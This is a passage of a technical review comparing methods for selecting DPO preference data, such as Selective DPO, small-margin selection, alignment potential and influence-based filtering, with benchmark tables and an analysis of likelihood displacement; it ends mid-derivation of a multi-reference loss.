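Selective DPO keeps A and B and trains on them in that order. With only the first split, it would have kept C instead of B, because C's first loss is 0.44 and B's is 0.47. Difficulty scores for single examples vary from run to run, and averaging reduces that noise. Averaging also makes a pair less likely to be kept when the scorers disagree on it. The loss rises faster for negative margins than it falls for positive ones, so if two pairs have the same average margin, the one with more disagreement gets the higher average loss.

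Each pair has to be scored by a model that did not train on it, because a model can learn a pair's label from the pair itself. If a scorer had trained on D, it might give D a margin of +0.8. The loss would then be 0.37, and D would appear easier than B, although nothing in the other pairs supports its label. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared several measures of difficulty in image classification. They found that the measures agreed closely, except that one network's training loss after 180 epochs no longer tracked the others. They suspect that the network had memorised its training images and reached almost zero loss on all of them. A model memorises far less in one pass of DPO than in 180 epochs, but even that can make it harder to distinguish a pair that follows from the rest of the data from one that the model has simply seen.

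### Learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues first measured a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the earliest training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They compute it only on pairs outside the training data, so that it does not depend on when the model was trained on the pair. Validation loss is a substitute that takes less compute. Wu and colleagues had earlier used a measure similar to the learned step for images, the epoch from which a network always classifies an image correctly. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks learned the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, in a similar order, and the order was most similar within a family of architectures.

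Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were each trained ten times, using a different subset of the training data each time, and tested throughout training on the same 300 pairs from UltraFeedback. The order in which the models learned these pairs was consistent across runs and similar across models, so the ranking is a fairly stable property of the pairs and not an accident of the random seed. But a pair with a wrong label would also be learned late in every run, so we can't tell from this agreement why a pair is hard.

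The learned step takes too much computation to measure for a whole dataset, because the model must be tested after every update. For 300 pairs and 948 steps, that is about 284,000 evaluations in a single run. Validation loss needs one evaluation per pair and scorer. Gao and colleagues took the measure from the literature on curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples before hard ones. *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?* (Rampp, Milling and colleagues, 2024) studies such scoring functions. When Gao and colleagues averaged learned step and validation loss over each model's runs, the rank correlations between the two were 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928.

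These correlations are high partly by construction. Within one run, a pair counts as learned by the end only if its final margin is above 0.4, which is equivalent to a loss below 0.513, so every learned pair has a lower final loss than every unlearned one. The correlations justify using validation loss as a stand-in for the learned step, which is all the algorithm needs, but they are not independent evidence that either measure captures what a model can learn.

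Simpler measures do not rank the pairs in the same way as validation loss. Gao and colleagues divided the pairs into easy, medium and difficult by this loss and compared answer lengths, ArmoRM margins and GPT-4 rating margins across the three groups. Difficult pairs tended to have longer answers and more strongly negative reward margins, but the distributions overlapped so heavily that they describe the trends as not statistically significant. The overlap does show that neither length nor external margin can identify individual hard pairs, but the groups' averages could still differ. If the discarded pairs tend to have longer answers, that would matter for a method meant to filter by difficulty alone.

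### What happens without the hard pairs

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained SFT versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on Argilla-7k and on UltraFeedback. They compared three ways of presenting the data: all pairs in random order (plain DPO), all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs (60% of Argilla-7k or 50% of UltraFeedback) in random order. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, using ArmoRM as the judge instead of a language model.

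Training on the easy pairs beat plain DPO for all four models on both datasets. In the sorted runs, the win rate rose while the model trained on the easy pairs and fell once it reached the hard ones. Across the four models, the hard pairs in UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The drop was smaller on Argilla-7k, the cleaner dataset. The comparison is reasonably fair to plain DPO, because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for random order and used the same value for the other two setups.

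Most of the gain comes from leaving out the hard pairs, and little comes from the order of the rest. A model trained on the easy pairs in sorted order performed about as well as one trained on them shuffled. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and likewise found that showing easy examples first gave no significant benefit in ordinary training, though it did help when training time was short or some labels were wrong. Both conditions hold for one pass over UltraFeedback, so a benefit from the order would not have been surprising. Selective DPO still sorts the pairs it keeps, but a developer who shuffles them should lose little.

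The formal benchmarks use UltraFeedback and language models as judges. Most of the baseline figures come from *SimPO* (2024), whose method, also called SimPO, removes the reference policy from the loss. WPO is a variant that weights the pairs. In the table, LC and WR are the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The MT-Bench scores come from GPT-4, and all other figures are percentages.

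| Method | LC: Mistral 7B | LC: Llama 3 8B | WR: Mistral | WR: Llama | Arena-Hard: Mistral | Arena-Hard: Llama | MT-Bench: Mistral | MT-Bench: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| DPO, labels flipped by ArmoRM | 15.4 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| DPO, label smoothing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
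| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Selective DPO, LoRA | 25.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 17.0 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The 9–16% improvement that Gao and colleagues report in their abstract is in raw win rate, which rises by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. Length-controlled win rate rises less, by 12.0 and 6.7 points. Selective DPO scores higher on raw win rate than on length-controlled win rate, and plain DPO does the reverse, as one would expect if Selective DPO produced longer answers. Gao and colleagues list this tendency toward longer answers among the method's limitations. On Gemma and Qwen, too, Selective DPO beats SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but only matches them on length-controlled win rate.

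Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 beats that of WPO, the best of the other methods, by 2.7 points for Mistral and 1.8 for Llama. There is reason to be cautious about gaps of this size, because Selective DPO falls below both SimPO and WPO on Llama when it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

The DPO row is also a weaker comparison than the ArmoRM-judged experiment, because it comes from another group's training runs. *SimPO* reports that the best learning rate differs between methods and strongly affects benchmark scores. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but reused the other group's DPO result unchanged. They also suggest tuning the share of pairs to keep with an evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which they report the gains. The table has no row for a random half of the data,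 so readers can't separate the effect of choosing easy pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs.

### Do the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity?

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations, all with Mistral 7B on Argilla-7k. The most obvious is that hard pairs are mislabeled. To test this, they sorted the pairs by validation loss and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

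Swapping every label in the hardest group can help only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, swapping would correct those but corrupt the other 70%, leaving the group worse than before. The result therefore rules out a hard group made up mostly of reversed pairs, but not one in which a sizeable minority of reversed pairs causes most of the harm. The test is also limited because it used the cleaner of the two datasets.

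The flipping row in the table is better evidence. There, ArmoRM decides which UltraFeedback labels to reverse, so only the suspicious pairs change, but the length-controlled win rate rises by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. If wrong labels were the main problem and ArmoRM could find them, the gain would probably be larger. The label-smoothing row is less informative because label smoothing assumes that every label has only a 0.6 probability of being right, which heavily discounts the good pairs along with the bad ones.

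A second possibility is that the hard pairs come from a different distribution, so a model that moves from easy to hard pairs forgets what it learned earlier. To test this, Gao and colleagues mixed some randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted run, but the drop remained. Plain DPO had already suggested that forgetting was not the cause, since it mixes easy and hard pairs throughout training and still does worse than training on the easy ones. Raising or lowering the learning rate also did not remove or delay the drop.

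These experiments make forgetting and a badly chosen learning rate unlikely explanations, and they show that reversed labels don't fully explain the results. None of them tests the effect of model capacity. Showing that the pairs are too hard for this model, and not simply mislabelled, requires repeating the experiments with different models.

Gao and colleagues did so with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, again on Argilla-7k. For each size, they measured the win rate after training on different shares of the sorted data, over ten runs, then fitted a parabola to the points and took its peak as the best share. This was 63.7% for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B model and 81.3% for the 14B model. Wrong labels alone would not explain the rise, because all three models trained on the same dataset with the same errors. Some pairs that lower the 3B model's win rate seem to raise the 14B model's, as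 the hypothesis requires.

The evidence for the exact percentages is limited. They come from one model family, one dataset of about 7,000 pairs and one reward model as judge, and from a fitted parabola, which has a single peak even if the data don't. The step from 64% to 81% corresponds to roughly 1,200 pairs. A larger model might also be harmed less by a given number of bad labels, which would raise its best share even if it understood the hard pairs no better. The hypothesis also doesn't specifically explain the last 19% of pairs, which lower the win rate even at 14B. Those pairs may need a still larger model, or they may be bad for every model.

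Examples from the ranking suggest that it contains both hard but correctly labelled pairs and mislabelled ones, at different depths. Around the 60% mark for Mistral on Argilla-7k, Gao and colleagues show correctly labelled pairs that require a real skill, such as adding an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number written without separators, or translating from Japanese into Filipino. They describe the pairs at the end of the ranking as "likely mislabeled". One prompt there asks for punctuation to be added to a short phrase. The rejected answer adds it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length. Another prompt asks a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets, and a gushing paragraph is labelled as better than the plain answer "Yes."

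The easiest pairs explain why the scorers rated that paragraph poorly. In all three examples with the lowest loss, the rejected answer is written in the voice of an excited, giggling character, and the chosen answer is plain. A scorer trained on many such pairs learns that the giggling voice loses, so it assigns a high loss to a pair in which a similar voice wins. The loss is high because the pair goes against the dataset's usual preference, which the scorer has learned well, and not because the scorer lacks capacity. Validation loss measures how poorly the rest of the data predicts a label, so it is high when a distinction is beyond the model's ability, when the label is wrong, or when a correct preference is rare in the dataset.

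Other methods that look directly for label errors find similar pairs. *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates how likely each label is to be correct, describes a prompt from an UltraFeedback-based dataset that asks for a single category number and no other text. The chosen answer gives the right number but continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The method's confidence in the label is about 0.04. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scores pairs with ten reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. The models' scores still don't support some of the labels, even though the models were trained on those pairs, and the paper suggests that such labels may be incorrect. Models scoring pairs they weren't trained on should be at least as good at finding these labels, so Selective DPO is partly a label-error filter.

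*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, comes close to testing the hypothesis more directly by removing label error. It assumes access to an oracle reward model, so the true quality gap of every pair is known. Easier pairs still trained better models than harder ones. The advantage was greatest for smaller base models, which supports Gao and colleagues. But the study defines an easy pair as one with a large external margin, and this margin correlates only weakly with how easy the pair is for a DPO-trained scorer. The study therefore supports the general idea that small models gain less from fine distinctions, though it doesn't establish that validation loss identifies the pairs that require them.

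The loss function might also be at fault. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that DPO trains poorly on pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart, and attributed this to a gradient that points the wrong way. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, blame likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one. When two answers are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

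Pang and colleagues tested whether such pairs are useless or only unsuited to DPO. They took the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5 and first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on all the others. They then either stopped, continued with DPO on the 7,387 pairs, or trained on the chosen answers from those pairs with the ordinary SFT loss. Compared with stopping, the SFT stage clearly improved the length-controlled win rate and lowered the raw win rate only slightly, so the model could learn something from pairs that a filter would have discarded. The capacity hypothesis could still be true, because a model can imitate a good answer without being able to tell it apart from a slightly worse one. But a drop in performance under DPO doesn't prove that a pair contains nothing the model can learn. The benefit was limited to the closest pairs. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, which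 moved about half the data to the SFT stage, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%.

Gao and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, suggest that the discarded half contains useful pairs. The Mistral SFT model scores 40.7%. Plain DPO lowers this to 30.4%, and Selective DPO, which keeps 50% of the pairs, lowers it to 14.5%. Keeping 60% brings the score back to 28.6%. Part of the drop occurs because the model often gives the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program does not accept. Gao and colleagues also attribute the drop to the removal of mathematical pairs, which are common among the hard ones. The other three models lose less relative to plain DPO, with drops of 6.1 points for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. Pairs that are too hard to improve a chat win rate can evidently still help to preserve a skill, so the best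 share to keep depends on what the developer measures.

### Fewer scorers, smaller scorers and the cost

Training the six scorers takes as much computation as three plain DPO runs, and the final training takes half a run. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so running three scorers over the dataset without updating them takes about as much computation as one more plain run. The total is about 4.5 plain DPO runs, compared with about one for BeeS.

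Gao and colleagues report that reproducing Selective DPO on a 7B model takes about 8 GPU hours on H100s. This figure probably leaves out the scorers. A single plain run with an 8B model on UltraFeedback takes about 18 GPU hours on older A100s, going by the timings that Deng and colleagues report, and H100s are not plausibly fast enough to fit 4.5 such runs into 8 GPU hours.

Training fewer scorers saves compute. A single split gives every pair one held-out score and reduces the compute for the whole procedure to a little under that of two plain runs, but it makes the ranking noisier. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the length-controlled win rate rose with the number of scorers, and they chose six as a compromise between performance and compute.

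Smaller models can also serve as scorers. When a 3B model ranked the pairs for a 7B model, the 7B model still improved, but less than with its own ranking. The two rankings overlap a great deal, since pairs that are easy for a small Qwen model are mostly easy for a larger one too. If training compute grows in proportion to model size, 3B scorers would reduce the compute for scorer training from three 7B runs to the equivalent of about 1.3. The capacity hypothesis would predict the smaller improvement, because a 3B model should misjudge the pairs that only a 7B model can use. The improvement may also be smaller because a small model's ranking is less accurate in general.

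The scores can be reused, which matters more than either saving for anyone who trains the same model repeatedly. According to glorgao's *Introduction to SelectiveDPO*, the guide to the released code, the repository includes precomputed validation losses for the SFT versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A developer using one of these models and the same dataset can skip the scorers and use only half the compute of a plain run.

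## Why do some methods keep the pairs a model finds easy and others the pairs it finds hard?

Selective DPO and BeeS favour pairs with large implicit margins, the ones a model finds easy. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the tenth of a dataset with the smallest implicit margins. Models trained on that tenth often match or beat models trained on the full dataset. Yet Deng and colleagues found that training on pairs with implicit margins near zero worked less well than training on random pairs, and that pairs with strongly negative margins also gave poor results. Both groups used Llama models and UltraFeedback, so differences in models or data can't fully explain the conflict.

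### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

One reason to keep pairs with margins near zero is that the DPO gradient gives them much more weight than pairs with large positive margins. Qi and colleagues add that at a margin of zero, the scoring model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, so the label resolves the most uncertainty.

Both arguments are about margins near zero, but the rule selects pairs with the lowest signed margin first, so it takes a pair at −3 before a pair at 0. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable because they suggest a reversed preference, and their theory assumes the data has none. If the scoring model ranks at least a tenth of the pairs opposite to their labels, which is likely for data of this kind, every selected pair has a negative margin. The experiments therefore test different pairs from those the theory describes.

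The scorer is a Llama 3 8B model already trained with several rounds of DPO, and its own SFT checkpoint is the reference policy. Qi and colleagues trained a different model, the 8B SFT version of Tülu 3, on the selected tenth of each of four datasets: SHP (385,000 human-labelled pairs), Skywork (77,000), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). They also tested Selective DPO, a random tenth, and two methods adapted from SFT data selection, one favouring text that is hard to compress and the other favouring dissimilar examples. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The SFT model scores 2.6 before preference training.

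| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The small-margin tenth beats a random tenth by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, the sampling error of one such win rate is about 1.4 points, so the result on any one dataset is weak evidence, but the small-margin pairs come out ahead on all four datasets and on raw win rate too. Comparing the selected tenth with the full dataset overstates the benefit of selecting by margin. On Skywork the selected tenth beats all pairs by 2.4 points, but the random tenth already beats them by 1.5.

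Qi and colleagues also trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and tested them on RewardBench. The small-margin tenth beat the random tenth by 1.3 to 4 points in overall accuracy but lost to the full dataset on three of the four datasets. The paper reports that the small-margin tenth beats full training in over 67.5% of cases, though its table of RewardBench scores shows this in 11 out of 20. Accuracy fell most on reasoning, where the Skywork results were 61% for the selected tenth, 63% for a random tenth and 84% for the full set.

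Length explains part of the gain. Long answers can reach more extreme implicit margins, and the selected Skywork pairs are longer than average. Selecting the longest tenth gave an overall accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random selection and 75.9% for selecting the smallest margins. The whole procedure took 83 minutes on Skywork, about two thirds of the 126 minutes needed for DPO on all pairs, but this saving holds only if someone else has already trained the scorer.

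### Alignment potential: clear to the judge, not yet learned

A small implicit margin doesn't show whether the model has something to learn or whether the two answers are equally good. An external margin can separate these cases. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two in a measure they call alignment potential:

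$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)| - |\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The subtraction follows from the derivation of DPO, in which the implicit margin of a pair equals its external margin at the optimum. The difference between the two margins is therefore how far the model's implicit margin is from its optimal value.

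The measure uses absolute values because, without them, it would rank highest the pairs on which the reward model and the language model disagree most strongly, and some of those are the reward model's mistakes. In one example, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. The signed difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values, the difference is 0.7, below that version's average of about 1.3. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the top tenth of pairs under each version, its judgments matched the labels noticeably more often for the version with absolute values. However, that version also discards pairs on which the language model is wrong and could be corrected.

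Every DPO margin is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. Their "implicit margin" thus shows which answer is more probable under the untrained model. They had to tune $\beta$, which sets how much this margin counts. As $\beta$ approaches zero, pairs are ranked by external margin alone, and with a very large $\beta$ they are ranked by smallest implicit margin.

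They kept the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential in each of two datasets, about 24,000 pairs each, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct on them. Compared with a random 40%, this selection raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 and 6.2 points and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1. It also beat selection by either margin alone. A theorem in the paper shows that always training on the pair with the largest remaining gap takes less than half as many steps as uniform sampling. The theorem assumes exact preference probabilities, so it does not account for the label noise that made the absolute values necessary.

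Huang and colleagues then applied alignment potential to self-generated data. The model rewrote 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into new prompts and answered those, and a reward model labelled the answers. The researchers used alignment potential to select 10,000 of the new pairs. An earlier method, eva, selects by external margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Training data | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
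|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 prompts | 29.8 | 28.5 | 54.0 | 56.9 |
| Plus 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 | 35.8 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| Plus 10,000 new pairs, by external margin | 40.0 | 41.1 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Plus 10,000 new pairs, by alignment potential | 42.8 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

Alignment potential scores highest in every column of the table, but its lead depends on the model and the loss. It beats the external margin by almost 3 points on Llama and by at most 0.6 on Gemma. With DPO on Llama, adding 10,000 ordinary prompts worked as well as selecting by alignment potential. With SimPO on Llama, alignment potential leads ordinary prompts by 8 points, but part of that lead may come from rewriting the prompts, because the table doesn't include a random selection from the generated pairs. When Huang and colleagues selected prompts first and then rewrote them, Gemma's length-controlled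 win rate fell slightly below its result with ordinary prompts.

### Measuring a pair's influence

Margins are indirect evidence of a pair's value. The direct test would train the model with and without the pair and compare the results on validation data, which would require one training run per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use an influence function to approximate it. They take the gradient of the loss on the pair and the average gradient on a validation set, and compute their dot product. A positive value means that a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. For DPO the influence is

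$$I = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle v,\ g_c - g_r\rangle$$

where $v$ is the corresponding direction averaged over the validation pairs. The first part is the familiar weight of the pair, and the dot product measures whether its lesson agrees with the validation data.

Zhang and colleagues computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, Qwen 3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, and split the pairs into thirds. Further training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and turned their average margin negative. Training on the highest third lowered the test loss at first, then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. They interpret this as overfitting, in which a few margins become very large and many others shrink. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily. They attribute this to imperfect validation labels, which mean that the pairs that agree with them most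 strongly aren't necessarily the best.

Computing the influences took ten hours for the 1B model, so the paper proposes two substitutes that need no gradients. One is the implicit margin. The other, LossDiff, is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set. A large value means training on the validation data lowered the loss on this pair. The selection rule keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range of both measures. On Pythia 410M, which is small enough for the exact calculation, the rule and the exact influences gave similar results.

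For the larger models they set aside a fifth of UltraFeedback as validation data, trained for one epoch, scored the rest, and then trained for two epochs on the selected 64%. By the arithmetic used for Selective DPO, this takes about 2.6 plain DPO runs, compared with 1.6 for two epochs on all the training pairs. The win rates below are length-controlled and use AlpacaEval prompts, but they are much higher than in the other tables because each model is compared with its own SFT version.

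| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Reward-model filter, 64% | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Alignment potential | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Middle of LossDiff and implicit margin, 64% | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Only the dropped 36% | 61.2 | 58.3 |

These runs are also an independent test of alignment potential. It beat random selection by 5 and 7 points, which supports Huang and colleagues' findings, but for Llama it did worse than an ordinary reward-model filter. The dropped pairs still improved both models over their SFT versions. They were less useful than the selected pairs, but there were also fewer of them.

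### Four pairs under five rules

The table compares the rules on four invented pairs. Every rule uses the same implicit margin for a given pair, although the papers compute it from different models. The agreement column gives an invented value for the dot product in the influence formula. Influence is that value multiplied by $\sigma(-m)$, leaving out $\beta$.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | Agreement | Influence |
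|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and already learned | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| B: clear but not yet learned | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| C: two similar answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| D: model contradicts the label | 3.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.47 |

If each rule keeps two pairs, the result is as follows.

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Largest implicit margin | A, B |
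| Smallest signed implicit margin | C, D |
| Smallest absolute implicit margin | B, C |
| Highest alignment potential | B, C |
| Middle influence | A, C |

No pair passes every rule. The influence rule drops B, which looks like the most useful pair, because B has the highest influence of the four. In a real dataset, the rule cuts a smaller share from each end, so it might keep B. The rule drops D because the validation data contradict D's label. If the data supported that label, with an agreement of +0.5, D would have the highest influence, and the rule would keep B and C.

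### What could explain the disagreement

The conflict is partly about what "small implicit margin" means. Qi and colleagues use the signed value, so they mean pairs like D, while Huang and colleagues use the absolute value and mean pairs like B and C. Even so, Deng and colleagues tested both kinds and found both worse than randomly chosen pairs.

The scorers also differ. BeeS and Selective DPO use scorers trained on the dataset itself, so a negative margin means that the label goes against the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues' scorer learned its preferences elsewhere, so a negative margin may mean only that the dataset follows a different standard, which another model can learn from consistent examples. This would explain the conflicting results, but it remains untested. Qi and colleagues got nearly the same RewardBench accuracy when they switched to Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 scorers (74.9% and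 75.0%, against 75.9%), but those models had also learned their preferences elsewhere. A direct test would use each type of scorer on the same dataset, once to keep the easy pairs and once to keep the hard ones.

Some evidence suggests that it also matters whether the scorer was trained on the pair. Zhang and colleagues compute margins from a model that has already seen every pair once. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between implicit margin and influence fell from 0.67 early in training to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. This may be because, in the influence formula, a pair's weight approaches zero once the model has learned it, and so does its influence, however well the pair agrees with the validation data. Memorised labels would weaken the correlation further.

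Label noise should hurt a rule that selects the most negative margins first, and one result is consistent with this. On SHP, reward models trained on the lowest 5% of margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selected tenth of Skywork. The lowest 5% probably contains many wrong labels, which the next 5% dilutes. Confirming this would require adding a known amount of noise and comparing the rules.

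Selective DPO may have done poorly in Qi and colleagues' DPO runs because they kept only a tenth of the data. Gao and colleagues designed it to keep about half, and the easiest tenth may consist of pairs that any model learns at once. Its length-controlled win rate in those runs never exceeded that of a random tenth, although it did slightly better than random on all four datasets in Qi and colleagues' reward-model tests. They also may not have reproduced the method faithfully, since they describe it as using a reward model's uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues' procedure does not use. But the share kept can't be the whole explanation, because BeeS also keeps a tenth, and in the BeeS experiments selecting by large implicit margin alone beat random selection by 7 points in most settings.

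Which rule works best may depend on what the developer measures. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing hard pairs harmed performance on truthfulness tests. Gao and colleagues likewise linked the loss of arithmetic skill to mathematical pairs among those discarded. But hard pairs do not seem to preserve reasoning in general, since Qi and colleagues' selection of them did worse than random selection on the reasoning part of RewardBench for three of the four datasets.

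Zhang and colleagues suggest more broadly that a pair's value depends on the model. Their rule selects sets of pairs that overlap more within the Pythia family than between families. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that different models learn pairs in a similar order. Both can be true if models largely agree on which pairs are harder but differ in how many of the hard ones they can use, as the three sizes of Qwen 2.5 did. Neither finding explains why, of two groups training 8B Llama models, one favoured the easiest pairs and the other the hardest.

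### Likelihood displacement

Pairs like C may do harm even if their labels are correct, through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer's probability falls during DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this on held-out data too, where the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell. The lost probability must go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are paraphrases of the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

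Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the harmful kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Olmo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Because this happened with only one prompt, conflicts between training examples are not a necessary cause.

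The geometry of the model's output layer explains the result. Each token has a vector, and the model scores a token by the dot product of that vector with its internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen token "No" is at (−1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is at (−1.5, 0.2) and "Yes" is at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −0.2), and adding this to the state changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −0.79 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because the two negative answers share most of their direction and the subtraction removes it.

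For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

If $H_c$ is (2, 1), a near-copy at (2, 0.9) has a CHES score of −0.1 and a very different answer at (−1, 2) has a score of −5. Higher scores mean more similar answers and more displacement. On UltraFeedback and one other dataset, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures of wording, such as edit distance, did not. In a safety test, DPO training meant to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

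Displacement is thus a tested cause of harm from similar answers, but it supports only part of the case against hard pairs. It fits Deng and colleagues' poor results with margins near zero. It gives no reason to avoid pairs like B, whose answers differ clearly but which the model hasn't yet learned to rank. An implicit margin alone doesn't distinguish B from C. Displacement also isn't a specific reason to avoid pairs like D, because a strongly negative margin requires two answers that the scorer treats very differently. The harm also seems to depend on the task, since in Xiao and colleagues' chat experiments, pairs with small external margins left no model worse than it started.

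## Does it help to put several reference policies into the loss?

Reward models and held-out scorers determine which pairs are used for training. Extra models can also be added to the DPO loss as reference policies, which change how much each pair counts without removing any. The aim is for a small model to gain some of the strengths of several others while it learns from the pairs. So far, no multi-reference method has clearly beaten DPO with one well-chosen reference.

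A reference affects a pair through a single number, $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference. If $d_\theta$ is the same difference under the trained model, the implicit margin is $m = \beta(d_\theta - d_{\mathrm{ref}})$. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each pair, since the reference is frozen.

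### Two ways to combine references

The simplest construction computes one DPO loss per reference and adds them up, with weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sum}} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\sigma\big(\beta(d_\theta - d_k)\big)$$

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, proposed a second construction, MRPO, which combines the references inside one loss. They start from the RLHF objective and give it a separate KL penalty for each reference:

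$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

They could not solve this exactly, so they solved a lower bound. The solution has the same form as DPO's, with a "virtual" reference in place of the single one:

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x) = \Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

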